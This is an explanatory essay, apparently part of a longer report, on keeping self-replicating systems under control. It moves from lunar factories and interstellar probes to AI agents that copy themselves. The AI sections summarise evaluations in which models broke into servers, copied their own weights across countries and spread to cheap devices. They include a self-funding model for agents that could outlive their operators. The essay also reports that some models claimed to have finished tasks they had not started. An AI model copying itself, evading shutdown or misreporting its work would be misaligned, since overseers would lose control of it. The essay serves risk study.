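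How well withholding an outside part controls replication depends on the part. RepRap's motors would be useless for this because anyone can buy them. A part that takes a billion-dollar plant to make is much better, provided its maker cooperates and nobody copies the plant. Software is the weakest choice, because one leaked copy can supply every machine. AI agents also depend on outside resources, such as hosting and access to a model.

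The NASA team proposed two further controls. A counter in the instructions could stop replication after a set number of generations, and a radio signal from Earth could cut a factory's main power. The team thought the signal would be comparatively easy to arrange because a factory generates its power centrally, while an animal produces energy in every cell. But it warned that a machine able to repair itself might be able to rewire itself. A copying error could also delete the counter from the instructions that each machine inherits, and a machine without the counter would outbreed the rest.

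Machines that receive their instructions by broadcast from outside don't need to inherit a description of themselves. Each machine keeps von Neumann's constructor but has neither the copier nor the stored description. A central computer sends simple commands one at a time, and the machine carries out each one. Freitas and Merkle trace the fully stripped-down version to Ralph Merkle's 1992 work on molecular assemblers, proposed machines that would build things molecule by molecule. Merkle called his constructors "gutless wonders", barely able to take in a command such as moving an arm one nanometre to the left.

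Such constructors can be smaller and simpler, and an operator can switch all of them to a new product at once. Freitas and Merkle call the arrangement "inherently safe" because no constructor can function by itself. It also removes one cause of drift, since a machine that carries no description cannot pass on an error in it. The risk moves to the transmitter, because a wrong command reaches every machine, and anyone who takes over the central computer, or builds another that sends the same kind of signal, controls them all.

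Broadcasting instructions also requires the founder to be close enough that the signal delay is tolerable. A radio signal takes a little over a second to reach the Moon, which is acceptable for directing a factory there. It takes years to reach another star, so a probe sent there would have to carry its instructions with it.

### Whether anyone needs free-standing replicators

Chris Phoenix and K. Eric Drexler argued in a 2004 paper that manufacturers don't need self-replicating machines. Drexler's earlier writing on molecular assemblers had helped make the opposite view famous and inspired the "grey goo" scenario, in which tiny replicators escape and consume everything around them. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) summarises the paper with Phoenix as showing that molecular manufacturing would be simpler and more efficient without self-replicating systems.

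Phoenix and Drexler proposed factories made of tiny machines fixed in place, like equipment on a production line. Such a factory could make the parts for another, so capacity could still grow exponentially, but it could not move around or sustain itself on natural materials. A replicator that could do those things would be difficult to build and bring its maker little benefit, so they thought governments could and should prohibit it. They were more worried about people deliberately building weapons.

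One objection is that makers gain by raising closure. According to a passage quoted by Freitas and Merkle, a chip plant cannot make another chip plant, which is why each generation of plants costs more than the last. An assembler that could handle the materials it was made of would be as cheap as its products. A company with such machines could undercut one that had to buy its equipment, and each outside part it learned to make would lower its costs further.

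This does not fully answer Phoenix and Drexler, because a factory can make all its own parts and still depend on people for instructions, power and refined materials. RepRap also suggests that it is not always economical for a machine to make every part itself, since cheap factory parts are a better choice than home-printed ones. The incentive to make parts locally is strongest where imports are expensive, as they would be on the Moon.

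The incentive to replace outside parts also grows with the number of copies. Suppose freight to the Moon costs $1,000 a kilogram, and $500 million of research would raise the closure of a 100-tonne factory from 95 to 96 percent. Each later copy would need one tonne less freight, saving $1 million. The research would lose money for an owner planning ten copies but save twice its cost for an owner planning a thousand. A founder who relies on withholding parts to keep control should therefore expect the pressure to replace them to increase as the lineage grows, which is also when losing control would do the most harm.

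## Copying errors and selection in von Neumann probes

A founder who sends a self-replicating probe to another star cannot control it by withholding a part it needs or by sending timely orders, so the founder must rely on what was built into the first copy. All the evidence on how the probe's descendants would behave comes from models, and in several of these a single assumption determines the result.

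### The proposals and the reply

According to Freitas and Merkle, Michael Arbib was the first to suggest self-replicating interstellar probes in the scientific literature, in 1974. Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, sketched a design called REPRO to show that the idea was plausible. He adapted it from Project Daedalus, a British study of an uncrewed flight past a nearby star. REPRO would weigh about 10.7 million tonnes, 94 percent of it fuel, and travel at 12 percent of the speed of light. On arrival it would land a 443-tonne package on a moon of a giant planet. Over 500 years, the package would grow into a 346,000-tonne factory, which would take another 500 years to build one new probe. Without the factory, the package would need 390,000 years to build a probe.

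To guard against copying errors, Freitas proposed that the package carry six memory stores, each with a full description of the probe. The factory's computers would read two stores at a time and consult a third if those differed, while robots would bury the other three on the far side of the moon in case of disaster. Other robots, called Verifiers, would test samples of everything the factory made. He put the cost of a REPRO at very roughly $100 trillion, a hundred times that of Daedalus, so it would be worth building only if it and its descendants explored at least a hundred times as many star systems.

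In 1980, the physicist Frank Tipler used von Neumann probes to argue that humanity is alone in the Galaxy. He reasoned that if any other civilisation had ever launched one, its descendants would have reached every star long ago, yet nobody has found a probe in the solar system. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) gives published estimates of the time needed as 4 million to 300 million years, while the Galaxy is billions of years old. The astronomer Frank Drake, in a letter in Physics Today's *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982), objected to Tipler's "readiness to assume the possible to be the inevitable". He estimated that one launch at a tenth of the speed of light would take as much energy as the United States produced in a century, and he thought a civilisation would find better uses for that energy at home.

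Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983 that a prudent civilisation would not build self-replicating probes. As Wiley describes their argument, a mutation might lead the probes to destroy their makers, or to escape any limit on their numbers and turn all the matter in the Galaxy into more probes.

Prudence explains the absence of probes only if everyone is prudent. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, points out that civilisations are not unified, and that with good enough technology a few individuals could launch a fleet against everyone else's wishes. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) likewise cites the "monocultural fallacy", the mistake of explaining the silence by a behaviour that every civilisation would have to share. This is a good objection to Sagan and Newman's explanation of why no probes have come,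 but it doesn't weaken their warning, because a risk can be worth avoiding even if somebody else will take it. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) calls the warning "an important objection" and proposes a form of machine expansion that does not depend on unconstrained replication.

### How quickly variants take over

If each act of copying has a chance u of introducing a lasting change, the chance that a probe n copying steps from the original is still unchanged is

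(1 − u)^n

If each copy has a probability u = 0.01 of containing a new error, a probe n = 40 generations from the original has about a 0.67 chance of being unchanged, so about a third of the probes at that distance have changed. The chance that the whole lineage is unchanged is much lower, at about 1 in 29,000 after ten doublings, because all 1,023 copies must be perfect.

Better copying greatly slows drift when errors are its only cause. Changed copies become as common as faithful ones after 693 generations at an error rate of 1 in 1,000, and after 693 million generations at 1 in a billion.

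Selection changes this. Let R be the number of variants for each faithful copy, and let variants make 10 percent more copies per generation. A fraction u of the faithful copies' offspring also turn into variants, which leaves 1 − u of them faithful. The ratio in the next generation is then

R(next) = (1.1R + u) / (1 − u)

Starting from zero variants, the table shows roughly how many generations pass before R reaches 1.

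| Error rate | Variants copy no faster | Variants copy 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 48 |
| 1 in a million | 693,000 | 121 |
| 1 in a billion | 693 million | 193 |

If copying becomes a million times more accurate, variants take a million times as long to take over without selection, but only four times as long with it. Under selection, each tenfold improvement in accuracy adds about 24 generations, because variants with a 10 percent advantage multiply tenfold in that time. More accurate copying therefore delays drift but cannot prevent it if variants that copy faster can survive.

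The model assumes that variants never change back, that their advantage is permanent and that neither type runs short of resources. It also treats average outcomes as certain. In a population of a thousand probes, a one-in-a-billion error would probably not occur for a very long time, so 193 generations is realistic only for an enormous population. Most importantly, u includes only errors that produce a working, faster copier, and these may be far rarer than errors in general.

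Freitas was more optimistic about drift. He assumed a mutation rate of about one in a million, as in living things, and concluded that significant evolution would need at least a million generations, or a billion years. Since he expected probes to explore the Galaxy in about ten million years, he thought the first waves would hardly evolve. But one such error takes about a million generations to appear in a single line of descent. If a million probes are copying themselves at once, one of them can be expected to make the error in every generation. According to the table, a variant with a 10 percent advantage would catch up in 121 generations, or 121,000 years at REPRO's pace. Freitas may still be right that the first waves would hardly evolve, because random errors would very rarely improve a design that engineers had already optimised for reproduction.

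### Stopping the variants

In the same model, removing variants works much better than preventing them. If something destroys one in ten variants in each generation, including the offspring of earlier variants, their growth factor falls from 1.1 to 0.99 and they no longer outgrow faithful copies. Accurate copying then makes a large difference again. Variants level off at one for every ten faithful copies if the error rate is 1 in 1,000, and at one for every eleven million if it is 1 in a billion.

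It is hard to identify what would do the destroying. According to Wiley, Tipler conceded that probes might mutate but thought engineers could build in restrictions so deep that no mutant would ever function. Wiley suggests that a checksum might be enough. This is a short number calculated from a file, and it will almost certainly change if the file does. A new probe would never switch on if its instructions failed the test.

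Each probe also has to copy any built-in check. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) considers a "kill code" that shuts down mutants, and notes that after a mutation the code might only raise a probe's death rate instead of stopping it at once. In the model above, that could still be enough if the extra deaths outweighed the faster copying. But a mutation could also disable the check, just as a copying error could delete the lunar factory's generation counter. No unmutated probe would then be there to inspect the mutant's offspring.

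The founder must also decide how much difference between probes to allow. A probe might accept others as its own kind if they differ only slightly, so that harmless changes are not fatal. But if each probe compares its offspring with itself, a hundred small, acceptable changes can add up to a large one. Comparing every new probe with a stored original avoids this as long as the original survives intact. Freitas's six memory stores were meant to keep it intact.

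### Separating the two causes of change

The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that divides any change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect transmission:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is the trait of interest, w is the number of offspring an individual leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term, the covariance of w and z, is negative if individuals with less of the trait leave more offspring. In the second term, Δz is the average difference in z between an individual's offspring and the individual, and E is the average over all parents, with those that have more offspring counting for more.

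Suppose 90 of 100 probes are faithful and 10 are variants. The faithful probes make two copies each, of which 1 percent are variants, while the variants average 2.2 copies each. If the old probes then wear out, the faithful share falls from 90 to about 88.2 percent, with selection and copying errors each accounting for 0.9 percentage points of the drop. When only half the probes are faithful, the same rates produce a loss of 2.4 points from selection and 0.5 from errors. A founder who improved the copying machinery at that stage would reduce only the smaller loss.

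The equation is an accounting identity that holds for any population, so it can't predict anything until somebody measures w and Δz. Pilgrim and colleagues separated the same two effects experimentally by running a version of their arithmetic test without a market. Nobody could run such an experiment on probes scattered over many light years, because the founder's reports would be centuries out of date.

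### Errors in the machinery

A probe can be badly made even if checksums keep its instructions free of errors. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that manufacturing errors could halt a lineage. Machines cut, weigh and weld with limited accuracy, so a slightly faulty probe builds a slightly worse one, even "without a single bit being changed" in its computers.

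He took the idea from biology. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, are partly made of protein themselves, so they help to make more ribosomes. Models from the 1970s showed that if ribosomes are less accurate than some threshold, each generation works worse than the last until the cell can no longer make proteins, an outcome called error catastrophe. Above the threshold, where living cells normally stay, the error rate settles at a stable level.

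In what Kowald calls a toy model of probes, each generation keeps a fraction q of the previous one's ability to function. After n generations the remaining ability S and the time T needed to build a copy are

S(n) = q^n

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

S_d is the level at which copying fails completely, and k sets the overall speed. Kowald assumed a loss of 5 percent per generation, failure at 10 percent of full function, and 500 years to build the first copy. With stars five light years apart and probes flying at 1 percent of the speed of light, the lineage covers its first 100 light years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in 114,000. Copying stops after 45 generations, so no probe gets beyond 225 light years.

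In the model, any loss eventually stops the lineage, so there is no threshold like the one in cells. Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe accurate enough to keep the lineage going, but argues that they would not want to. More accurate machinery takes longer to build, and a founder who lives for at most a few thousand years gains little from discoveries 40,000 years away. The founder would therefore choose a probe that copies quickly but inaccurately.

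Wiley had already argued, in response to Sagan and Newman's fear of mutation, that engineering could control copying errors. He noted that computer memory leaks charge and must be refreshed thousands of times a second, yet almost never produces an error that escapes correction. He also compared the roughly 100 billion copies needed to fill the Galaxy with the 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a human lifetime. Even if probes copied themselves no more reliably than cells, the risk of a "cancerous" probe arising anywhere in the Galaxy would be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer.

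The comparison is encouraging about how often dangerous mutations would arise, but less so about the damage they could do, because a tumour dies with its host while a mutant probe can move on to another star. Reliable memory does not answer Kowald's argument either, since a checksum cannot detect a worn bearing. Inspecting the parts would help, but the inspection instruments are also copies and may have errors of their own. Those errors need not make accurate copying impossible. Machinists have long made surfaces flatter than any they started with by scraping three plates against one another in turn. Machines can therefore sometimes make things more accurate than themselves, which Kowald's formula rules out.

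Wiley's other defence is that an advanced probe would be at least as intelligent as a human and would notice if its offspring were abnormal. He proposes dismissing any disaster we can't imagine happening to a group of "brilliant and wise humans exploring the galaxy". Intelligence would help with accidental errors, but it didn't keep Georgia's settlers or the squatters of New South Wales to their founders' rules. They understood the rules and broke them because they gained by it.

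Kowald's explanation also requires every founder to be impatient, because one patient founder could fill the Galaxy. His model leaves out selection by assuming that every copy loses exactly 5 percent. If some probes had a heritable design that lost only 1 percent per generation, their line would last about 229 generations instead of 45 and would come to occupy most of the territory. Selection would then favour accurate copying of the machinery, but not necessarily the founder's purpose, since a probe can copy itself well without ever reporting home.

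*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) points out that a probe population keeps expanding as long as probes replicate faster than they fail. If each probe makes two copies and 40 percent of them never work, the population still grows by a fifth each generation. This applies when failures disable some copies and leave others intact, but not when every copy inherits its parent's defects and adds more, as in Kowald's model.

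### Probes that eat other probes

Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj predicted in a letter to Physics Today that probes would eventually cannibalise each other, because a finished probe is a richer source of parts than raw rock and the code that prevented cannibalism would break down. Later writers used this idea to explain why no probes have reached Earth.

Wiley doubted that predators could catch enough prey. Probes spread outwards at top speed and stop only to copy themselves, and a predator must also stop to copy itself. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) also notes that predators with the same top speed as their prey would have trouble catching them.

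Forgan tested the idea with a standard model of predators and prey, applied to a network of 500 stars with probes travelling between neighbours. At each star, leaving out arrivals and departures, the number of prey X and predators Y change according to

dX/dt = bX(1 − X/K) − aXY

dY/dt = cXY − mY

Here b is how fast prey copy themselves, K is how many of them the star's resources can support, and a is how readily predators destroy them. Predators multiply at a rate c for each unit of prey and die at a rate m.

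With Forgan's values, the populations around a single star with room for 20,000 prey settle at about 1,000 prey and 430 predators. The full network behaved similarly in his basic case, and took 200 to 400 million years to settle when few probes moved between stars. When he let growth rates or resources differ from star to star, the populations kept fluctuating, but plenty of prey survived. He concluded that predators could not explain the absence of probes.

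The result is less comforting for a founder who cares about more than survival, because predators have removed 95 percent of the faithful probes that the star could support. The number of predators is steady only when the number of faithful probes, X, equals m/c. This value does not depend on b, the rate at which faithful probes copy themselves, so faster copying produces more predators but does not increase the steady number of faithful probes. Forgan's simulations begin with both predators and faithful probes present, so they cannot show how likely predators are to appear. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* suggests that if mutation produced predators once, it would presumably do so repeatedly.

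### Competition at the frontier

Selection doesn't require copying errors if the colonists differ from the start. The economist Robin Hanson used this idea in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), which models interstellar colonists who land at a star, gather resources, and launch "seeds" towards other stars. He assumes that the colonists' values vary or can change, that each colony decides for itself, and that whoever reaches an empty star first gets it. Nobody enforces property rights ahead of the frontier, which would be hard to do against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

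Under these assumptions, the leading edge comes to consist of colonies that advance as fast as they can without dying out. If a colony there waited until it could build 1,000 seeds, of which ten would survive to found new colonies, a rival could launch as soon as it had built 100, still expect one survivor, and pull ahead. As long as leading colonies can expect more than one surviving offspring each, one of them can give up some of the surplus for speed. Hanson concludes that at a stable frontier an average of one seed per colony survives. The colonists maximise x/T, the distance between generations divided by the time between them, subject to leaving at least one successor.

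Probes that spend time on anything besides copying themselves are at a disadvantage. Suppose probes take 50 years to cross the five light years between stars, then 500 years to build a copy. One type first spends 50 years surveying each star, as its founder intended, while the other skips the survey. Along a single line of stars, the type that skips the survey travels 10,000 light years in 1.1 million years, while the surveyors travel only about 9,170. The surveyors keep the stars they already hold, but the faster type has already taken every star they reach after that.

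A founder who foresaw this could tell the probes to launch their copies before surveying, so that surveying wouldn't delay expansion at the frontier. This works for a purpose that can wait, but not for a rule such as leaving inhabited systems alone, because a probe that obeys gives up resources that a rival that ignores the rule will take.

Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists left behind would hurry after the frontier instead of building lasting civilisations, so a region the wave had crossed might look almost as empty as the space around Earth. He acknowledged that he had not properly considered slower waves of colonists with different values, or coordination among colonies. In a later essay, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson wrote that how our descendants behave there depends on how strongly they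 coordinate during a crucial era. A founder who wanted to preserve a slow or resource-intensive purpose would therefore need to establish that coordination before the colonies scattered, because no later order could catch up with the fastest of them.

Hanson's rule that the first to arrive gets the star also leaves out anyone already living there. Freitas asked whether a probe would have any right to use another people's solar system. He calculated that the material loss would be trivial, since a giant planet's atmosphere could fuel about ten trillion probes. He still expected that humanity would probably try to destroy an alien probe that began copying itself on one of Jupiter's moons without permission.

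## How AI agents copy themselves

An AI agent can copy itself without copying the model it runs on or the computer underneath, because both can belong to somebody else. An interstellar probe would have to carry or build everything its copies needed. The agent can start helper agents on its operator's account, copy its agent files and keep renting a model, or copy the model's weights too so that it no longer has to rent one. Who can stop a copy depends on what it still has to get from others.

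### Helpers, agent files and weights

An AI agent with a long job may start a helper agent, give it part of the work and collect the result. The operator permits and pays for the helper, so closing the operator's account stops every helper at once. Even a helper that can start more helpers only loosely fits the definition of a self-propagating system, because it gathers no resources beyond the operator's budget.

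Copying an agent's files can move it off its operator's account. OpenClaw, an open-source program that became very popular in early 2026, runs an AI agent from a few text files totalling about 50 kilobytes. If an owner tells her agent to copy itself, the agent can use her login to rent a server, install OpenClaw there, copy its files across and start the program. The two agents then have the same name, instructions and memory. Both send their questions over the internet to an AI company's model, since neither has the model's weights, and someone pays the company for the answers.

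Such a copy needs a hosting company, a model provider and usually a way to pay them. Either company can cut it off, but the copy can switch to another, much as RepRap's builders could buy motors anywhere. In early 2026 only the most capable models could keep an agent working for long, so a few companies had real power over these agents. That power shrinks as more models become good enough, especially ones that anyone can download.

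A copy with its own weights doesn't need a model provider, but it needs much more storage and computing power. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte, which is twenty million times the size of the agent files.

| What the agent copies | Size | Time at 10 megabits a second | Time at 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent files | 50 kilobytes | 0.04 seconds | almost none |
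| Weights of a mid-sized model | 119 gigabytes | 26 hours | 16 minutes |
| Weights of a large model | 1 terabyte | 9 days | 2 hours 13 minutes |

The lower speed is that of a slow home connection. Moving a terabyte between data centres is easier than running the model, because a large model needs several specialised chips (GPUs) with enough memory to hold it. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, so an agent running on one of those models would have to steal the weights. Theft is unnecessary for open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights.

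Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, concludes that a model that reproduces by copying its weights file cannot evolve, because the copies are exact. Hintze also tested models that train their own successors. In the simplest version, a tiny model writes out a 1,791-byte program. Software supplied by the experimenter runs the program to build a new model, which learns to write out the same program. This is von Neumann's scheme, in which a machine both carries out and copies the same description. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of 20 offspring were exact copies, and every error was fatal. When the program also contained text that did nothing, an error in that text could be harmless, and later generations inherited it.

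Training a successor is much harder for a model that contains useful knowledge. Even with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pretrained models, it took billions of tokens and days of GPU time, and the successor ended up with only part of its parent's knowledge. Hintze considers this infeasible for large models at present, so the practical way to duplicate one is to copy its file.

### Testing the steps separately

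The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) first separately measured the skills an AI agent needs to copy itself. Its *RepliBench*, released in April 2025, contains 65 tasks in 20 groups, which cover obtaining a model's weights, getting a copy running on a new computer, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping the copy running outside human control. UK AISI tested seven leading models in a sealed environment, with simulated payment firms and cloud companies where possible.

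The best model scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of the 20 when tested only on the hardest versions. The scoring was generous, since a task counted as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded. A model that succeeds on only 7 percent of its attempts would then pass about half the time.

The models were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency. They never passed an identity check that required a selfie and a matching fake ID, and they struggled to steal weights protected by realistic defences or to set up copies that would keep running. Some reported finishing tasks they had not started, and others refused to continue once they identified the environment as simulated, so the scores may understate what they could do.

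The Institute designed the tests mainly to rule out danger, reasoning that a model unable to perform the parts probably cannot perform the whole. But a model that can perform each part may still fail at the whole. For example, a model that completes each of ten steps 90 percent of the time will complete all ten in a row only 35 percent of the time.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites later results from the Institute, in which models' measured ability to copy themselves rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. The Institute saw no models try to copy themselves without being asked.

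### Copying from server to server

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested all the steps of copying in a single task. They put an AI agent on one server and told it to break into another, copy a model and its agent software there, and get the model running. Each target had one planted weakness that was easy to exploit, and no extra defences. A run succeeded if the new copy answered a request.

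The Qwen models, open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models had no access to theirs, so they copied Qwen's instead. Their runs test whether an agent can install an AI system on a machine it has broken into, but the installed system is not a copy of the agent. The table gives the results for the first target.

| Model | Weights copied | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
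|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |

The best result for true self-copying is therefore 33 percent, not the better-known 81 percent. Refusals made a large difference but were an unreliable safeguard. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 62 percent of runs against the first target, none against the second and 78 percent against the third.

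Claude's success rate at copying itself rose from 6 percent for Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81 percent for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, a commentator named Casanova-Mazet called this trajectory the "genuinely new" part of the study. Opus 4 had already taken full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only two, so none of the gain came from better hacking. Later versions were better at moving the weights and setting up the model, which are ordinary skills that developers have good commercial reasons to improve.

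The researchers also tested whether the copies could make copies. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19 percent of runs against the first target, 9 percent against the second and 6 percent against the third, again excluding refusals. They restarted each stage from a saved success. If the stages were independent, an unattended chain of three would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. The decline probably reflects differences between the targets more than worsening copies, since the weights were exact duplicates, unlike the worn machinery that Kowald's probes pass on.

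A smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, then completed such a chain. From a single prompt on a server in Canada, it copied itself to the United States, from there to Finland and from there to India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened until the researchers stopped the experiment. This shows that a copy can run its own weights and copy itself again, though one chain cannot show how often that would happen.

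The researchers had prepared one target for each copy, so the copies formed a chain rather than a doubling population. If the authorities shut copies down, a lineage grows only if the average copy produces more than one working successor before it is shut down. At a success rate of 33 percent, each copy would have to attack more than three servers as easy as these targets, and at 6 percent, about seventeen. Each successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so finding enough targets would be a bigger constraint than time.

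Air and colleagues think that finding suitable servers would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. In the study, the researchers gave the agents each target's address. A suitable server must be vulnerable, reachable over the internet and equipped with enough GPU memory, and few servers meet all three conditions. Unlike the test applications, real web applications also rarely store the login details for the underlying server.

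Detection is harder to judge. Hintze expects covert spread to be easy to notice because current models are so large. Air and colleagues agree that large transfers and newly started models leave visible signs, but point out that companies doing ordinary AI work produce the same signs every day.

### Spreading across cheap devices

Household devices far outnumber GPU servers, so copies that need GPU servers have few places to run. Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at Anthropic, tested whether small models could use household devices instead. Anthropic published their results on 12 October as *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. In one experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

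In another experiment, the researchers ran a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 on fifteen Android TV boxes, splitting the model across them because no single box had enough memory. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, puts the price of a box at about $55, so all fifteen cost roughly $825. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 500-token answer would take about 21 minutes.

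A small model can run on one cheap device, but it can do less than a larger one. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes putting a model with 1 billion parameters on a small home computer and giving it a list of three devices it could control. The model tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was one evening with one model, but it illustrates how hard it is to find a model small enough to fit and capable enough to spread.

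Anthropic's test of spreading used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices on an isolated network. The researchers planted a self-copying program on one machine, with instructions to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. With so few trials, that result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 28 to 99 percent. No other open-weight model in the test completed every step. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

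Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and heads the software company CIQ, called the experiment "engineered to succeed". According to Nolan, Kurtzer objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register.

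The AI agents in the Palisade and Anthropic studies were told to spread, but this is a weaker objection to the studies than it seems. Both studies address only whether agents can copy themselves, not whether they would try, and somebody who wanted to release such an agent would also tell it to spread. The objection is a good one against anybody who cites the studies as evidence that agents will copy themselves unasked.

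The missing logins matter more, and Anthropic's researchers call the result an upper bound on success against real devices. Many cheap gadgets are badly secured, but the test doesn't measure how many of them an agent could break into.

The most serious limitation is that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server, because the simulated devices were too small for it. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread. The arrangement is more like Merkle's proposed broadcast-controlled constructors, which can do nothing without a central computer, than a lineage of independent copies. Saxton quotes the researchers' admission that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

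Every copy in Palisade's chain ran its own weights and directed the next step, so the chain did not have this weakness, but it needed expensive servers. Together, the studies show that current open-weight models can copy themselves independently onto suitable machines with weak security, and that larger ones can direct the installation of models across small devices. Neither study shows independent copies spreading on cheap hardware, or an agent finding its own targets on the open internet.

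Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 at this work by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They project that a population of such copies would take days to double, which is slow by the standards of computer worms, but that it would have no central point to shut off. In Hintze's study, published in November, two open-weight models with 27 and 31 billion parameters wrote a working program for a self-reproducing model. None of the eighteen compressed models run on a local computer did. Writing such a program is a different skill from spreading between devices, but the result suggests that the smallest models still need to improve.

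One of Anthropic's results complicates Hintze's conclusion about exact copies. The researchers let small models write notes for their successors, and Nolan reports that the first generation completed the setup task 45 percent of the time, while later generations reached up to 84 percent. The weights had not improved, but later copies could use the earlier notes. A lineage can therefore change through its agent files even if every copy has identical weights. The notes improved performance here, but they could pass on a mistake or an altered purpose just as easily.

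Copying only an agent's files doesn't require a break-in or a GPU. The models tested in *RepliBench* could rent servers and handle cryptocurrency in early 2025, and the text files take less than a second to send. For an agent like OpenClaw that rents its model, paying to keep a copy running is harder than making one.

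## How AI agents earn the money to run and copy themselves

An AI agent that rents its model and its server keeps running only while somebody pays for both. If it pays from its own earnings, its founder can lose interest or disappear and the agent will carry on. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the break-even condition for such an agent as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

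E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a day, and the right side is its running cost over the same period. The table describes each cost, with invented figures for one agent.

| Cost | What it pays for | Example, per day |
|---|---|---|
| C_inf | running the model (inference), priced by the token or by GPU time | $60 |
| C_tool | outside tools and other AI services | $8 |
| C_cloud | a rented server and storage | $5 |
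| C_tx | fees for cryptocurrency transactions | $2 |
| C_retry | work wasted on failures and second attempts | $15 |
| Total | | $90 |

Transaction fees are included because such agents would probably use cryptocurrency. Anyone or anything that holds a wallet's cryptographic key can spend from it, whereas banks want to know which person owns an account.

The condition uses averages, so an agent can meet it and still run out of money in a bad week. With $600 saved and no income, the agent in the table would last less than seven days. The formula also omits advertising and refunds, which could be large for an agent that has to find its own customers.

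Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence:

- At level 1, a human sponsor supplies the agent's accounts and computing power, and can stop it by withdrawing them.
- At level 2, the agent controls its own money and breaks even. It still depends on one host, which can shut it down however much money it has.
- At level 3, it can also set up copies with other hosts and pass on its keys, instructions and memory. The lineage survives if it makes copies faster than others shut them down.
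- At level 4, it can also change its own strategies, tools and code when prices or platform rules change.

An agent can reach these levels out of order. The model in Palisade's chain copied itself across four countries without earning anything, because the researchers paid for the servers it broke into.

### How long it takes to pay for a copy

Once an AI agent earns more than it costs, it can save up for a copy. If a new copy costs K, and the agent earns r and spends c each day, the time between copies is

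T = K / (r − c)

Suppose the agent in the table earns $120 a day, which leaves a surplus of $30. Setting up a copy costs $60, and the copy needs another $540 to cover six days of running costs until its first customers pay, so K is $600 and T is twenty days. If every copy did equally well, the number of copies would double every twenty days and exceed 260,000 within a year.

Small changes in revenue greatly affect this growth. If revenue falls by 10 percent, to $108 a day, the surplus falls by 40 percent and T rises to 33 days. The lineage would then have only about a thousand copies after a year. The agent could shorten T by giving each copy less money to start with, but more copies would run out of money before they earned any.

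### Why the surplus disappears

Growth would slow long before the lineage reached 260,000 copies, because copies with the same skills look for the same work. Suppose each copy does ten jobs a day, and the price per job starts at $12 and falls by ten cents with every additional thousand copies.

| Copies | Price per job | Daily surplus per copy | Days to pay for another copy | Daily surplus of all copies |
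|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12.00 | $30 | 20 | $30 |
| 10,000 | $11.00 | $20 | 30 | $200,000 |
| 15,000 | $10.50 | $15 | 40 | $225,000 |
| 20,000 | $10.00 | $10 | 60 | $200,000 |
| 29,000 | $9.10 | $1 | 600 | $29,000 |
| 30,000 | $9.00 | none | never | none |

The population settles at 30,000, where ten jobs bring in exactly the $90 that a copy costs to run. If cheaper models then cut the running cost to $60, the lineage would grow again and settle at 60,000 copies. The price would fall to $6 a job, so customers would get the whole benefit and each copy would again have nothing left over.

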